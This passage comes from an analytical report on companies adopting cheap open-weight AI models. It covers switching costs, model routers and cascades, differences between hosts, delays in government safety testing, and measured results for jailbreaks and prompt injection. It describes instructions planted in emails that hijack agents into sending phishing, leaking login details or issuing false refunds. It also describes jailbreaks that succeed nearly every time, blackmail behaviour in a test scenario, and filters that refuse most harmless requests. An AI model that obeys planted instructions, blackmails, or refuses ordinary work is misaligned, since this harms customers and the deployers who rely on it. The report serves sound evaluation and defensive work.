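A company's size also affects whether it switches to a cheaper model. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, said in Singh's *Why businesses are choosing cheap Chinese AI models over AI giants* that many companies build a product on a closed model and move to an open-weight one as they grow. The switching rule helps to explain this. Migration takes engineers' time however many tasks there are, while the saving grows with every task. At 1,000 tasks a month, the refund firm would save only $450, which wouldn't cover the work of switching.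 Large deployers therefore have the strongest reason to switch, and their mistakes reach the most people.

### Objections to the argument

Some buyers do pay extra for assurance. In December 2025, open-weight models still handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens, even though they were far cheaper. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in ability, or that buyers may mark open-weight models down over reputation, privacy or customer support. Privacy clearly matters to Lindy, which runs DeepSeek through an American host. But the buyer itself would suffer from all of these problems. Gordner told NPR that Comment.io stayed with premium models to avoid losing two or three weeks to a cheaper model's mistakes. That potential loss is large, but it has nothing to do with safety tests. Nobody in these sources says they paid more because a model had undergone more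 safety testing.

The fear of losing customers in a scandal can also make a developer more careful. This works well for faults that customers can see, and Lindy ruled out Kimi K2.5 almost immediately. Rare incidents are harder to trace, because the victim may not know which model was involved, and the model may be out of use before anyone finds out. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. But developers last longer than their models, so a company that wants to sell to banks for a decade still has a reason to be careful.

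A high price isn't reliable evidence of good safety testing, either. Price is a poor guide even to ability, which is much easier to measure. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the same 50 tasks, each of which was to turn a report about an attack into a rule for detecting it. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1 at a total cost of $2, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. The difference in scores is too small to rank the leading models, but Claude Opus 5 cost about 25 times as much. The study did not measure safety. A deployer that wants a well-tested model has to look for the safety tests themselves.

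The best reply to the whole argument is that a firm can spend part of its saving on safeguards. Suppose the refund firm pays $10,000 a month for an employee to check risky actions before the assistant takes them, and this prevents nine in ten of the extra incidents. If the cheap model would have caused five extra incidents a month, an average of half an incident remains, which costs everyone $22,500. Adding the $10,000 for checks brings the total to $32,500, still less than the $45,000 saved, so the cheap model with checks is better for everyone than the expensive model without them.

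The firm's estimate of n also determines whether it buys the checks. At five extra incidents a month, the checks save the firm $40,500 of its own money, which is more than they cost. At one, they save it only $8,100, which is less than they cost, though customers would gain another $32,400. A firm that assumes there will be no extra incidents will see no benefit in the checks.

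## How does automatic routing change which model does the work?

So far, the refund firm has had to choose one model for all its tasks. With a router, it can send some emails to the cheap model and the rest to the premium one. Some routers predict how hard a request is before any model answers it. Others, called cascades, try the cheap model first and pass the request on if the answer looks weak.

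### Predicting which requests are hard

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built an early and influential version of the predictive design. They paired a strong model, GPT-4, with a cheaper and weaker one, Mixtral-8x7B. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The main source was 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one.
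2. Train a small program on the requests and the winners, so that it can estimate the probability that the strong model would win on a new request.
3. Set a threshold. If the estimate is below it, the request goes to the weak model, and otherwise to the strong one.

A higher threshold sends more work to the weak model and saves more money. Ong and colleagues report cutting costs by more than half on some benchmarks with little loss of quality. But they trained their router on people's preferences between answers. Those preferences can show when the weak model's reply is equally good, though they reveal very little about whether it would obey instructions hidden in an email.

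The savings depend on whether the router can distinguish easy requests from hard ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which the cheap model is right 90 percent of the time and the expensive one 99 percent. If the router can't distinguish between requests, it can only mix the two models at random, and must send 89 percent of requests to the expensive model to be right 98 percent of the time. Even if that model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, the bill is only about 11 percent lower than it would be if the expensive model handled every request.

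A trained router sometimes does no better than choosing models at random. When Elbakoury and colleagues tested one on 2,500 new questions, 96.28 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 96.32 percent for random selection at the same cost. Ong and colleagues' routers did beat random selection in their own tests, so the benefit seems to vary with the models and the tasks.

### Checking the cheap answer first

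Cascades for language models go back to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). In one test, the system read financial headlines to determine which way the price of gold was moving. Each headline went first to GPT-J, a small and cheap model. A separate scoring program rated the answer's reliability from 0 to 1, and the system accepted any answer that scored above 0.96. The remaining headlines went to a second cheap model, with a threshold of only 0.37, and GPT-4 answered the rest. The cascade cost 80 percent less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percent more accurate, partly because the cheap models sometimes got headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong.

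The cost of a cascade includes running the cheap model on every request and checking its answers. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade on 1,319 school maths problems, with GPT-6 Luna answering first and GPT-6.1 Sol as the backup. It matched Sol's accuracy at 2.19 times lower cost. Leaving out the cost of checking would have raised that figure to 2.70.

A cascade with a poor checker can look cheap while returning wrong answers. In a further test with small Qwen models, one checker accepted any answer to which it gave a confidence rating of 90 or more, and 81 percent of those answers were wrong. A simple program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27 percent of first answers, but all of those were right.

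Checking is harder with agents because the cheap model may take actions. If it has already issued a refund, passing the email to a better model won't recover the money. A cascade suits the refund assistant only if other software holds each action until the check is done.

### What commercial routers optimise

Victor Su-Ortiz, who markets models for the Chinese developer MiniMax, told NPR that companies are cutting costs partly by routing different kinds of work to different models. Several large platforms now sell this routing as a standard feature.

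Microsoft offers a router in Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. In the default mode, the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within about 1 to 2 percent of the best for that prompt. A cost-saving mode widens the range to about 5 to 6 percent, and a quality mode ignores cost.

OpenRouter's Auto Router uses a fast model to rate eleven aspects of each request, such as the type of task and its difficulty. The router then chooses a model by weighing these ratings against current prices, benchmark results and how much of the conversation each model has already stored.

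According to AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's version routes between only two models, which the deployer chooses from the same family, such as two Claude models. One is the baseline, and the router switches to the other only when it predicts a sufficiently better answer.

| Router | What it weighs | How a deployer can limit the models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Quality, cost and response time | A list of permitted models, which new models don't join automatically |
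| OpenRouter | Type of request, prices, stored text and benchmark results | Lists of allowed and excluded models |
| AWS | Predicted quality and cost | A choice of two models from one family |

None of the three companies lists safety test results as a factor. OpenRouter gives examples of its eleven aspects but not the full list, so one of them could concern safety. But the aspects describe the request, not the model's safety record.

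All three routers let the deployer restrict the choice of models, but a firm that keeps the default settings may use models that nobody there chose. One edition of Microsoft's list includes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alongside Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenRouter's pool in December 2025 included DeepSeek 3.2. Neither company says how much default traffic these models receive. Amazon doesn't let a router move work between model families, so a customer who picks two Claude models will never get an answer from DeepSeek.

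Some deployers add a rule that sends medical, legal, financial and security questions to the strongest model, however easy they look. Elbakoury and colleagues write that most production systems do this, but they cite no survey. The rule is the closest these designs come to accounting for safety, but it depends on the subject of the request, so it can miss an email with hidden instructions that looks like any other complaint about a late parcel.

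There is little independent evidence of how much money routers save in real use. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports that the router saved 51.1 percent on 272,876 production requests over four months. That came to $12,249, or about 4.5 cents a request, but LiteLLM sells the router and produced the figures itself.

### Routing the refund assistant

Suppose the refund firm's router sends 80 percent of tasks to the cheap model. The average cost per task is then

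0.8 × $0.05 + 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.14

The monthly bill falls from $50,000 to $14,000. A cascade that sent the same 20 percent of tasks to the expensive model would cost $0.15 a task, plus the cost of checking, because it would run the cheap model on those tasks first.

Routing saves a smaller percentage if the hard tasks are also longer. If the 20 percent of tasks that go to the premium model each use three times as many tokens as the others, routing lowers the average cost from $0.70 to $0.34 a task. The firm still saves 36 cents a task, but that is 51 percent of the bill instead of 72 percent.

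The same arithmetic gives the risk of hijacking. Suppose attacks succeed against the cheap model 20 percent of the time and against the premium model 2 percent of the time. These rates are invented, and a later section reports measured ones. If planted emails are as likely as other emails to reach the cheap model, the average attack success rate is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

The result depends on where the router sends the planted emails, which may differ from where it sends the rest. The table assumes 50 planted emails a month.

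| Planted emails sent to the cheap model | Attack success rate | Expected successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 |
| 30% | 7.4% | 3.7 |
| 80% | 16.4% | 8.2 |
| 96% | 19.3% | 9.6 |
| All | 20% | 10 |

An attacker seeking a refund for an order that never existed has good reason to write a short, ordinary message. If the router classifies such messages as easy, nearly all emails from such attackers will reach the cheap model. The firm would then get 80 percent of the possible saving but take on almost all of the extra risk.

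Under the switching rule from the previous section, if each incident costs the firm $9,000, moving every task to the cheap model saves the firm money as long as fewer than about 28 planted emails arrive each month. The limit is the same if a router sends the cheap model 80 percent of planted emails and 80 percent of the rest, because the saving and the extra risk shrink by the same proportion. If the router still sends it 80 percent of all emails but these include every planted one, the limit drops to about 22. Routing can therefore be a worse deal for the firm than using the cheap model for everything.

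### Where routers send harmful requests

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested where routers send openly harmful requests. They ran 50 prompts through three open-source routers built with Ong and colleagues' method and two commercial routers from Amazon.

| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Open-source, matrix factorisation | 4% |
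| Open-source, BERT classifier | 8% |
| Open-source, language-model classifier | 48% |
| Amazon, Claude models | 10% |
| Amazon, Llama models | 69% |

The router's choice of model made a large difference for these requests. In the open-source tests, the weaker model, Mistral-7B, complied with all the plainly worded ones, while the stronger model, GPT-4o, refused them all. The routers seemed to choose by subject more than by difficulty, since all three sent at least 98 percent of very simple sums to the strong model.

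This is only weak evidence that routers can classify malicious messages as routine. The models are old, 50 prompts is a small sample, and a user who openly asks for something harmful is different from a stranger who hides instructions in an email. The results also vary so much between routers that no single figure would apply to the refund firm. The firm would have to send planted emails through its own router and count how many reach each model.

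Elbakoury and colleagues add that a router is itself a new target for attackers, who may try to influence which model it chooses.

### Why a report on one model doesn't describe a routed system

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers one model, tested under stated conditions. A firm that uses a router would need a similar report for each model in the pool, and would also need to know how much of each kind of work each model receives. That mix can change without the firm deciding to change it. OpenRouter's Auto Router takes current prices into account, so a price cut could bring a model more requests the same day. If the share of planted emails reaching the cheap model rose from 80 to 95 percent, the refund assistant's attack success rate would rise from 16.4 to 19.1 percent.

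The pool of models that a router chooses from can also change. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to its pool and removed four older models, including DeepSeek-V3.1. Customers on the default settings got the new pool without reinstalling anything, while those with their own list of permitted models did not get the additions. The cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis told readers that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." He meant that a firm's software can keep working while the answers change, including what the system refuses to do. Even a fixed list doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, because a developer can change a model without changing its name, as Elbakoury and colleagues point out.

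Outages can also change which model does the work. When a model fails, Microsoft's router sends the request to the next most suitable one. By default, the replacement can be any model in the pool, but if the deployer has made a list, it comes from that list. Suppose the refund firm's list contains only its two models and the premium one goes down for a day. Until it returns, the cheap model handles every email and the attack success rate is 20 percent, which a trial run on a normal day would not have shown.

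Average scores can hide these problems. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model answers 99 percent of requests correctly but always fails on one type of question about drug interactions, which makes up the other 1 percent. A router that sends every request to the cheap model still meets a target of 99 percent of the expensive model's quality. Planted emails can be even rarer. If 50 arrive among 100,000 tasks and the cheap model follows the instructions in every one, the share of tasks done correctly falls by only 0.05 percentage points. The firm has to measure planted emails separately to notice the problem.

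Deployers can check afterwards which model gave each answer, because all three platforms identify it. The mix of models may still change from one month to the next. Microsoft recommends using a fixed model instead of the router for work with special compliance requirements.

### The same model on different hosts

Even when a router always picks the same open-weight model, the company hosting it can vary. OpenRouter first selects a model and then one of the companies that host it, based on price, speed, reliability and the customer's preferences. Hosts may compress the weights or leave out filters, as earlier sections described, and may also use different settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 may therefore not hold on another company's service, as CAISI warned.

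*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), published by Anzen Research, shows how large such differences can be. It tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in two set-ups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning and its own filter switched on. In the other, the American company Together ran the official weights with reasoning switched off and no filter.

| Measure | Moonshot, reasoning and filter on | Together, reasoning off and no filter |
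|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour in a blackmail scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |

The range for blackmail comes from scoring the same answers in two ways. Moonshot's set-up looks safer on the first three measures, but it also refused most of the harmless requests. Agarwal attributes those refusals to the filter, because most of the harmless requests got an empty answer.

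This is a small study by one author, with 100 runs of the blackmail scenario in each set-up, and Moonshot had not yet responded when he published it. The host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed at once, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the gap. But the gap does mean that a single score for "Kimi K3" could badly mislead a deployer.

OpenRouter's Auto Router chooses how much reasoning to use as well as which model, so the reasoning setting, one of those that differed in Agarwal's comparison, can change between two requests from the same customer. A firm may also lose Moonshot's filter if it moves from Moonshot's own service to an American host to keep its data in the United States.

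## How much safety testing do low-cost models get before they are widely used?

Businesses can start using a new low-cost model within days, but government testers have taken from a week to eight months to publish results. Z.ai published no safety results of its own for GLM-5.2. Customers started using the model in June 2026, and the first government findings on its safeguards came out in mid-July.

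### GLM-5.2's first month

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June and released the weights three days later. The South China Morning Post reports that the launch coincided with an order from Washington to suspend top American models overseas. OpenAI also held back several new models that month, and Quartz (2026) reports that the disruption left many businesses looking for alternatives.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since release |
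|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.ai releases the weights | 0 days |
| Late June | In the first full week, daily tokens on Vercel grow about 27-fold and customers about 80-fold | 1–2 weeks |
| 7 July | Quartz reports that GLM-5.2 is among the five most used models at LaunchLemonade | 21 days |
| 8 July | CAISI finishes its assessment | 22 days |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes the assessment | 31 days |

Harpreet Arora, an executive at Vercel, gave the growth figures to CNBC. He said customers had adopted GLM-5.2 faster than any other model Vercel tracked in 2026. The figures are multiples of a starting level he didn't give, so they don't show how much customers were using the model. The number of customers grew about three times as much as the number of tokens, so average use per customer fell by about two-thirds. Many of the new customers were probably just trying the model out. But LaunchLemonade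 serves regulated industries, and GLM-5.2 was one of its most used models before CAISI had finished testing.

CAISI (2026) took nine days to release the finished assessment. UK AISI published its own tests of the model's hacking ability on the same day, 17 July.

To see a hijacking result before switching to GLM-5.2, the refund firm would have had to wait 31 days and give up roughly $40,000 in savings, at the prices worked out earlier. It could instead have switched at once and gone back if the results were bad, but its customers would have borne most of the losses from any incident in the meantime.

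The assessment also became outdated quickly. Z.ai issued its release statement for GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after CAISI published its findings, and results for one version may not apply to the next.

### What developers and hosts publish

Z.ai reported nothing on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so there was no measurable safety claim to check against CAISI's own findings. Z.ai had published coding results, and it claimed that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found this claim too generous. It tested GLM-5.2 on software problems that it had written and kept private, so that no model could have trained on the answers, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI did reproduce Z.ai's scores on a science test and a maths test.

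Z.ai may have run safety tests and kept the results private. Cost is unlikely to have prevented testing, since the hypothetical $1 million programme from an earlier section would have taken about 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million.

Companies that host these models don't necessarily do the missing safety tests. NVIDIA offers GLM-5.2 through its own platform, and its page for the model names eight benchmarks, all of which measure ability. The page lists the testing data as "Undisclosed". When Microsoft announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1, it said that it had tested the model. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion article in Just Security by a former State Department official, no other major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not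 been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the evaluation to the customer.

The same article, whose author wants the US government to restrict Chinese models, goes too far in claiming that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation while Chinese developers do neither. DeepSeek's researchers published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*, and Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of good documentation practice. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the paper came out that September, so early users did not have it.

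The largest American developers still publish more about safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Sol, described earlier, cover how the models behave as well as what they can do. A firm considering GLM-5.2 in June had nothing comparable from Z.ai on hijacking or safeguards.

Buyers may be unable to compare two developers' safety results even when both are published. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and found no single safety protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently. Developers define the attacker differently, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges to score the answers.

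The number of attempts alone can change a result completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 – (1 – p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent over ten attempts and 87 percent over a hundred. One developer could therefore report 2 percent for a single attempt and another 87 percent for a hundred, even if their models are equally resistant. The higher figure is more relevant to the refund firm if a thief can keep sending emails until one works.

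### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known independent grades twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel uses public material and whatever the companies supply.

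The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade-point scale (A = 4.0, B = 3.0, C = 2.0, D = 1.0, F = 0). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the highest scores, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports those for xAI and DeepSeek.

| Developer | Home country | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) |
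| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | F |

Meta came fourth. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of low-cost open-weight models, ranked below Meta but above xAI, an American company that sells access to its Grok models. Mistral, whose model could do the refund task for about 4 cents, failed too. A buyer can't infer a developer's grade from its prices, its nationality or whether it releases weights. The Future of Life Institute describes inadequate safety as a global problem and points out that the United States, China and Europe each have one failing company.

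The rankings also change quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth of eight in the previous edition, ahead of Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed all five well behind the top three, with major gaps in their disclosures about risk assessment. By July, Meta had climbed two places and xAI had dropped three. The leaders have also slipped in one respect. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development.

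These grades are only a rough guide to testing. They apply to companies, and eWeek warns that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs. They also cover matters other than testing, such as governance. If the six areas counted equally, a developer with a perfect 4.0 for risk assessment and zero for everything else would average 0.67, barely above xAI's failing score. A company that tests carefully may also get a low grade if it discloses little, and only five of the eight companies answered the reviewers' survey for the previous edition.

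Neither Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, nor MiniMax is among the nine companies the index grades, although both companies' models are popular on OpenRouter and Vercel.

### Why outside results arrive late

Few organisations have the staff, computers and access to test a large model thoroughly. CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, or about one every four months, according to the Just Security article published that summer. The turnover on OpenRouter showed that popular models are replaced faster than that. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing at CAISI. It also says that UK AISI's published tests covered only American systems until 2026.

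Some of those reports also have little to do with safety. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* describes a May 2026 report in which CAISI found that Chinese models trailed the American leaders by about eight months. CAISI's report covered cybersecurity, software development, maths, science and abstract reasoning. Its findings help a government judge how close the competition is, but a firm can't use them to learn whether a model would obey instructions hidden in an email.

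Testers could start earlier if developers gave them a model before its release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026 to encourage this. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, national security agencies will run classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. The order doesn't require safety tests or give the government power to block a launch.

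Thirty days of early access would be enough for a useful assessment. If CAISI began assessing GLM-5.2 on the day of its release, the work took 22 days. With early access, it could have finished eight days before the launch.

But the order probably won't help a firm much when it is choosing a cheap model. A Chinese developer has little reason to give an unreleased model to American security agencies, and is not required to. The order focuses on advanced hacking ability, so a model less capable than the leading ones may not qualify. The benchmarking is also classified, so a firm that deploys a model may never see the results.

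Officials can also delay publishing test results. The Just Security author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do with them. This is one person's account, though the public record is consistent with a long delay. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 came out.

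CAISI and UK AISI were much faster with Kimi K3. Moonshot began offering the model on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published a joint assessment about a week later, before Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. The Just Security article treats this as proof that governments can publish results in days. But the assessment covered only cyber, so a firm that wanted to give Kimi K3 access to its mailbox still had no government result on how easily the model could be hijacked.

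### Does releasing the weights bring more testing?

Supporters of open-weight models reply that anyone can test them, so it matters less if the developer's report lacks detail. Tse and colleagues argue that outsiders can check a developer's claims by testing the model, and that red teams can attack it with the same tools criminals would use.

The GLM-5.2 case supports part of this argument, since CAISI needed no help from Z.ai to test the model. Open weights also allow tests that are impossible through a chat window, such as retraining a model for harm and measuring how dangerous it becomes. Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case tests necessary before an open release. They cite an August 2025 study in which OpenAI researchers adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the results with other open and closed models to estimate the added risk.

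The earliest outside tests tend to measure what a model can do. By the end of June, two software companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had tested GLM-5.2 on security work. eWeek reports that Semgrep measured how well the model found a common flaw that lets one user open another user's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct, slightly ahead of two set-ups using Claude Code. It also solved 28 of the 59 hacking challenges Graphistry gave it. These results are useful to a security team looking for a cheap bug-finder, but they don't show how often GLM-5.2 refuses a malicious request or follows a hidden one.

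Companies have a reason to test the abilities they might use or sell. Fewer have a reason to pay for safety tests, because the benefits often go to someone else, as in the refund firm's calculation.

Testing the largest models on one's own computers is also expensive. Renting access from a host is cheaper, and one researcher, Agarwal, was able to test two set-ups of Kimi K3 that way. But testers who rent access usually can't retrain the model, and their results depend partly on the host's settings.

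Once the weights are public, there may also be many versions to test, and results from testing the original may not apply to retrained versions such as Cursor's Composer 2. Tse and colleagues concede that the benefits of openness depend on whether outsiders have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

### A framework co-written by Z.ai

Tse and colleagues published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the other three at Z.ai. The framework's recommendations don't require Z.ai or anyone else to run a particular test or publish the result.

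The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can release the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should hold the model back until it has been re-evaluated. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as new training data or new abilities as an agent.

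How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. If it surpasses them, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model well below that level needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation.

The framework doesn't define "well below" in months, so it isn't clear where GLM-5.2 would fall. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

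Testing less capable models less makes sense for catastrophic misuse, because a weaker model adds little to what criminals can already get elsewhere. It makes less sense for a deployer worried about hijacking. A hijacked model can send a customer's details to a thief even if it is a year behind the leading models, and the existence of stronger models does not reduce the harm to that customer.

Z.ai had already become more cautious by the time the framework appeared. It released the weights for GLM-5.2 three days after announcing the model. For GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, it cited the risk of misuse and gave vetted security partners access first. Z.ai then broadened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 was initially available only through Z.ai's own services, and that Z.ai promised the weights in two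 weeks. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Abdullahi also attributed the delay to safety work.

The staged release gave Z.ai time to find problems before it lost control of the weights. Tse and colleagues describe the order of the steps but don't give the evaluation results, which a deployer needs to judge whether GLM-5.3 is suitable for its own use.

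## How well do low-cost models resist misuse and hijacking?

Outside testers have mostly found low-cost models easier to misuse and hijack than the best closed models. The gap varies with the model, the attack and the software around the model. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, resisted every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried, while some closed American models have done badly in other tests.

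Hijacking tends to harm the deployer and its customers, while misuse mostly harms people who have never dealt with the deployer. A deployer choosing a model therefore has most reason to look at hijacking results, and a government worried about crime at misuse results.

### The first tests of DeepSeek

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 common jailbreak prompts within days of its release in January 2025, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). Other leading models blocked at least some.

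In September 2025, CAISI published a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details.

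A multiple such as 12 is hard for a deployer to use without the underlying rates. If the American models followed 1 percent of planted emails, R1-0528 would follow 12 percent, and the refund firm would expect 5.5 extra incidents from 50 planted emails, just over its limit of five. If the American rate were 0.1 percent, the firm would expect about half an extra incident.

### Two reports with no safety tests

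CAISI didn't test safeguards or hijacking for its next two reports on Chinese models. For its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured ability, downloads and censorship. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English. It scored 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

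In May 2026, CAISI reported on the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated that the model could solve 32 percent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, while GPT-5.5 could solve 71 percent.

Buyers could easily mistake a CAISI evaluation of one of these models for proof that it passed a safety test. A low score for hacking ability is only mildly reassuring, and only about what a criminal could do with the model.

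### DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals

The research organisation FAR.AI ran tests that CAISI had left out. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent V4 Pro requests for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every plain request, but when the researchers used three kinds of jailbreak, 98 to 100 percent of the attacks succeeded in every subject.

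None of the three jailbreaks needed advanced knowledge of machine learning. The quickest took about 15 minutes of work and the slowest about two and a half hours. The quickest was also the most successful, at 100 percent. Somebody had shared it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it still worked without any changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were likely to be useful as well as compliant.

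A deployer that tested V4 Pro only with plain requests would have given it a perfect score. The tests ran through DeepSeek's official service, so any filters there failed to stop the attacks. DeepSeek could still block a known jailbreak on that service, but not in downloaded copies.

Struppek and colleagues didn't report results for the same attacks on closed models, so their work can't show how much more vulnerable V4 Pro is than those models. They also didn't test hijacking. A model that a dishonest user can manipulate may also follow instructions planted in an email, but a deployer would need to test that separately.

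### GLM-5.2's mixed results

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. CAISI tested attacks with four malicious aims, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination of aim and hiding place, it used one set of scenarios to pick the most effective of its 31 public attacks, then measured how often that attack worked on a fresh set. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

A model can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable. If 100 attacks all fail, the rule of thumb from an earlier section implies that the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, an average of 1.5 of the refund firm's 50 planted emails would succeed. Developers can also train their models to resist attacks that are already public, so tests that use those attacks may understate the risk.

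CAISI also ran a harder test, an automated search that kept looking for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran the search five times, with only one malicious goal and one place to hide the attack, so the ranking might change in a wider test. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

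The misuse results varied by subject and by how openly malicious the request was.

| Test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, with and without public jailbreaks |
| 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese ones |

The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This is a much better result than DeepSeek V4 Pro's in FAR.AI's tests, although the attacks were different.

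The exploit tasks gave the model up to 300 steps and stated no malicious purpose. People who defend software do similar work, but a criminal can get the same help by not mentioning their purpose.

How useful that help is depends on the model's ability. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the full set of 41 exploit tasks, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The closed models' higher scores were measured with their outer filters switched off, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use its lower ability.

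The biology test measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer counted as much as an accurate one. GLM-5.2's higher rate shows that its refusals are weaker, but not how much it would help someone trying to cause harm.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from using that ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers exploit tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

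| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploit tasks ending in the attacker running any code it chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

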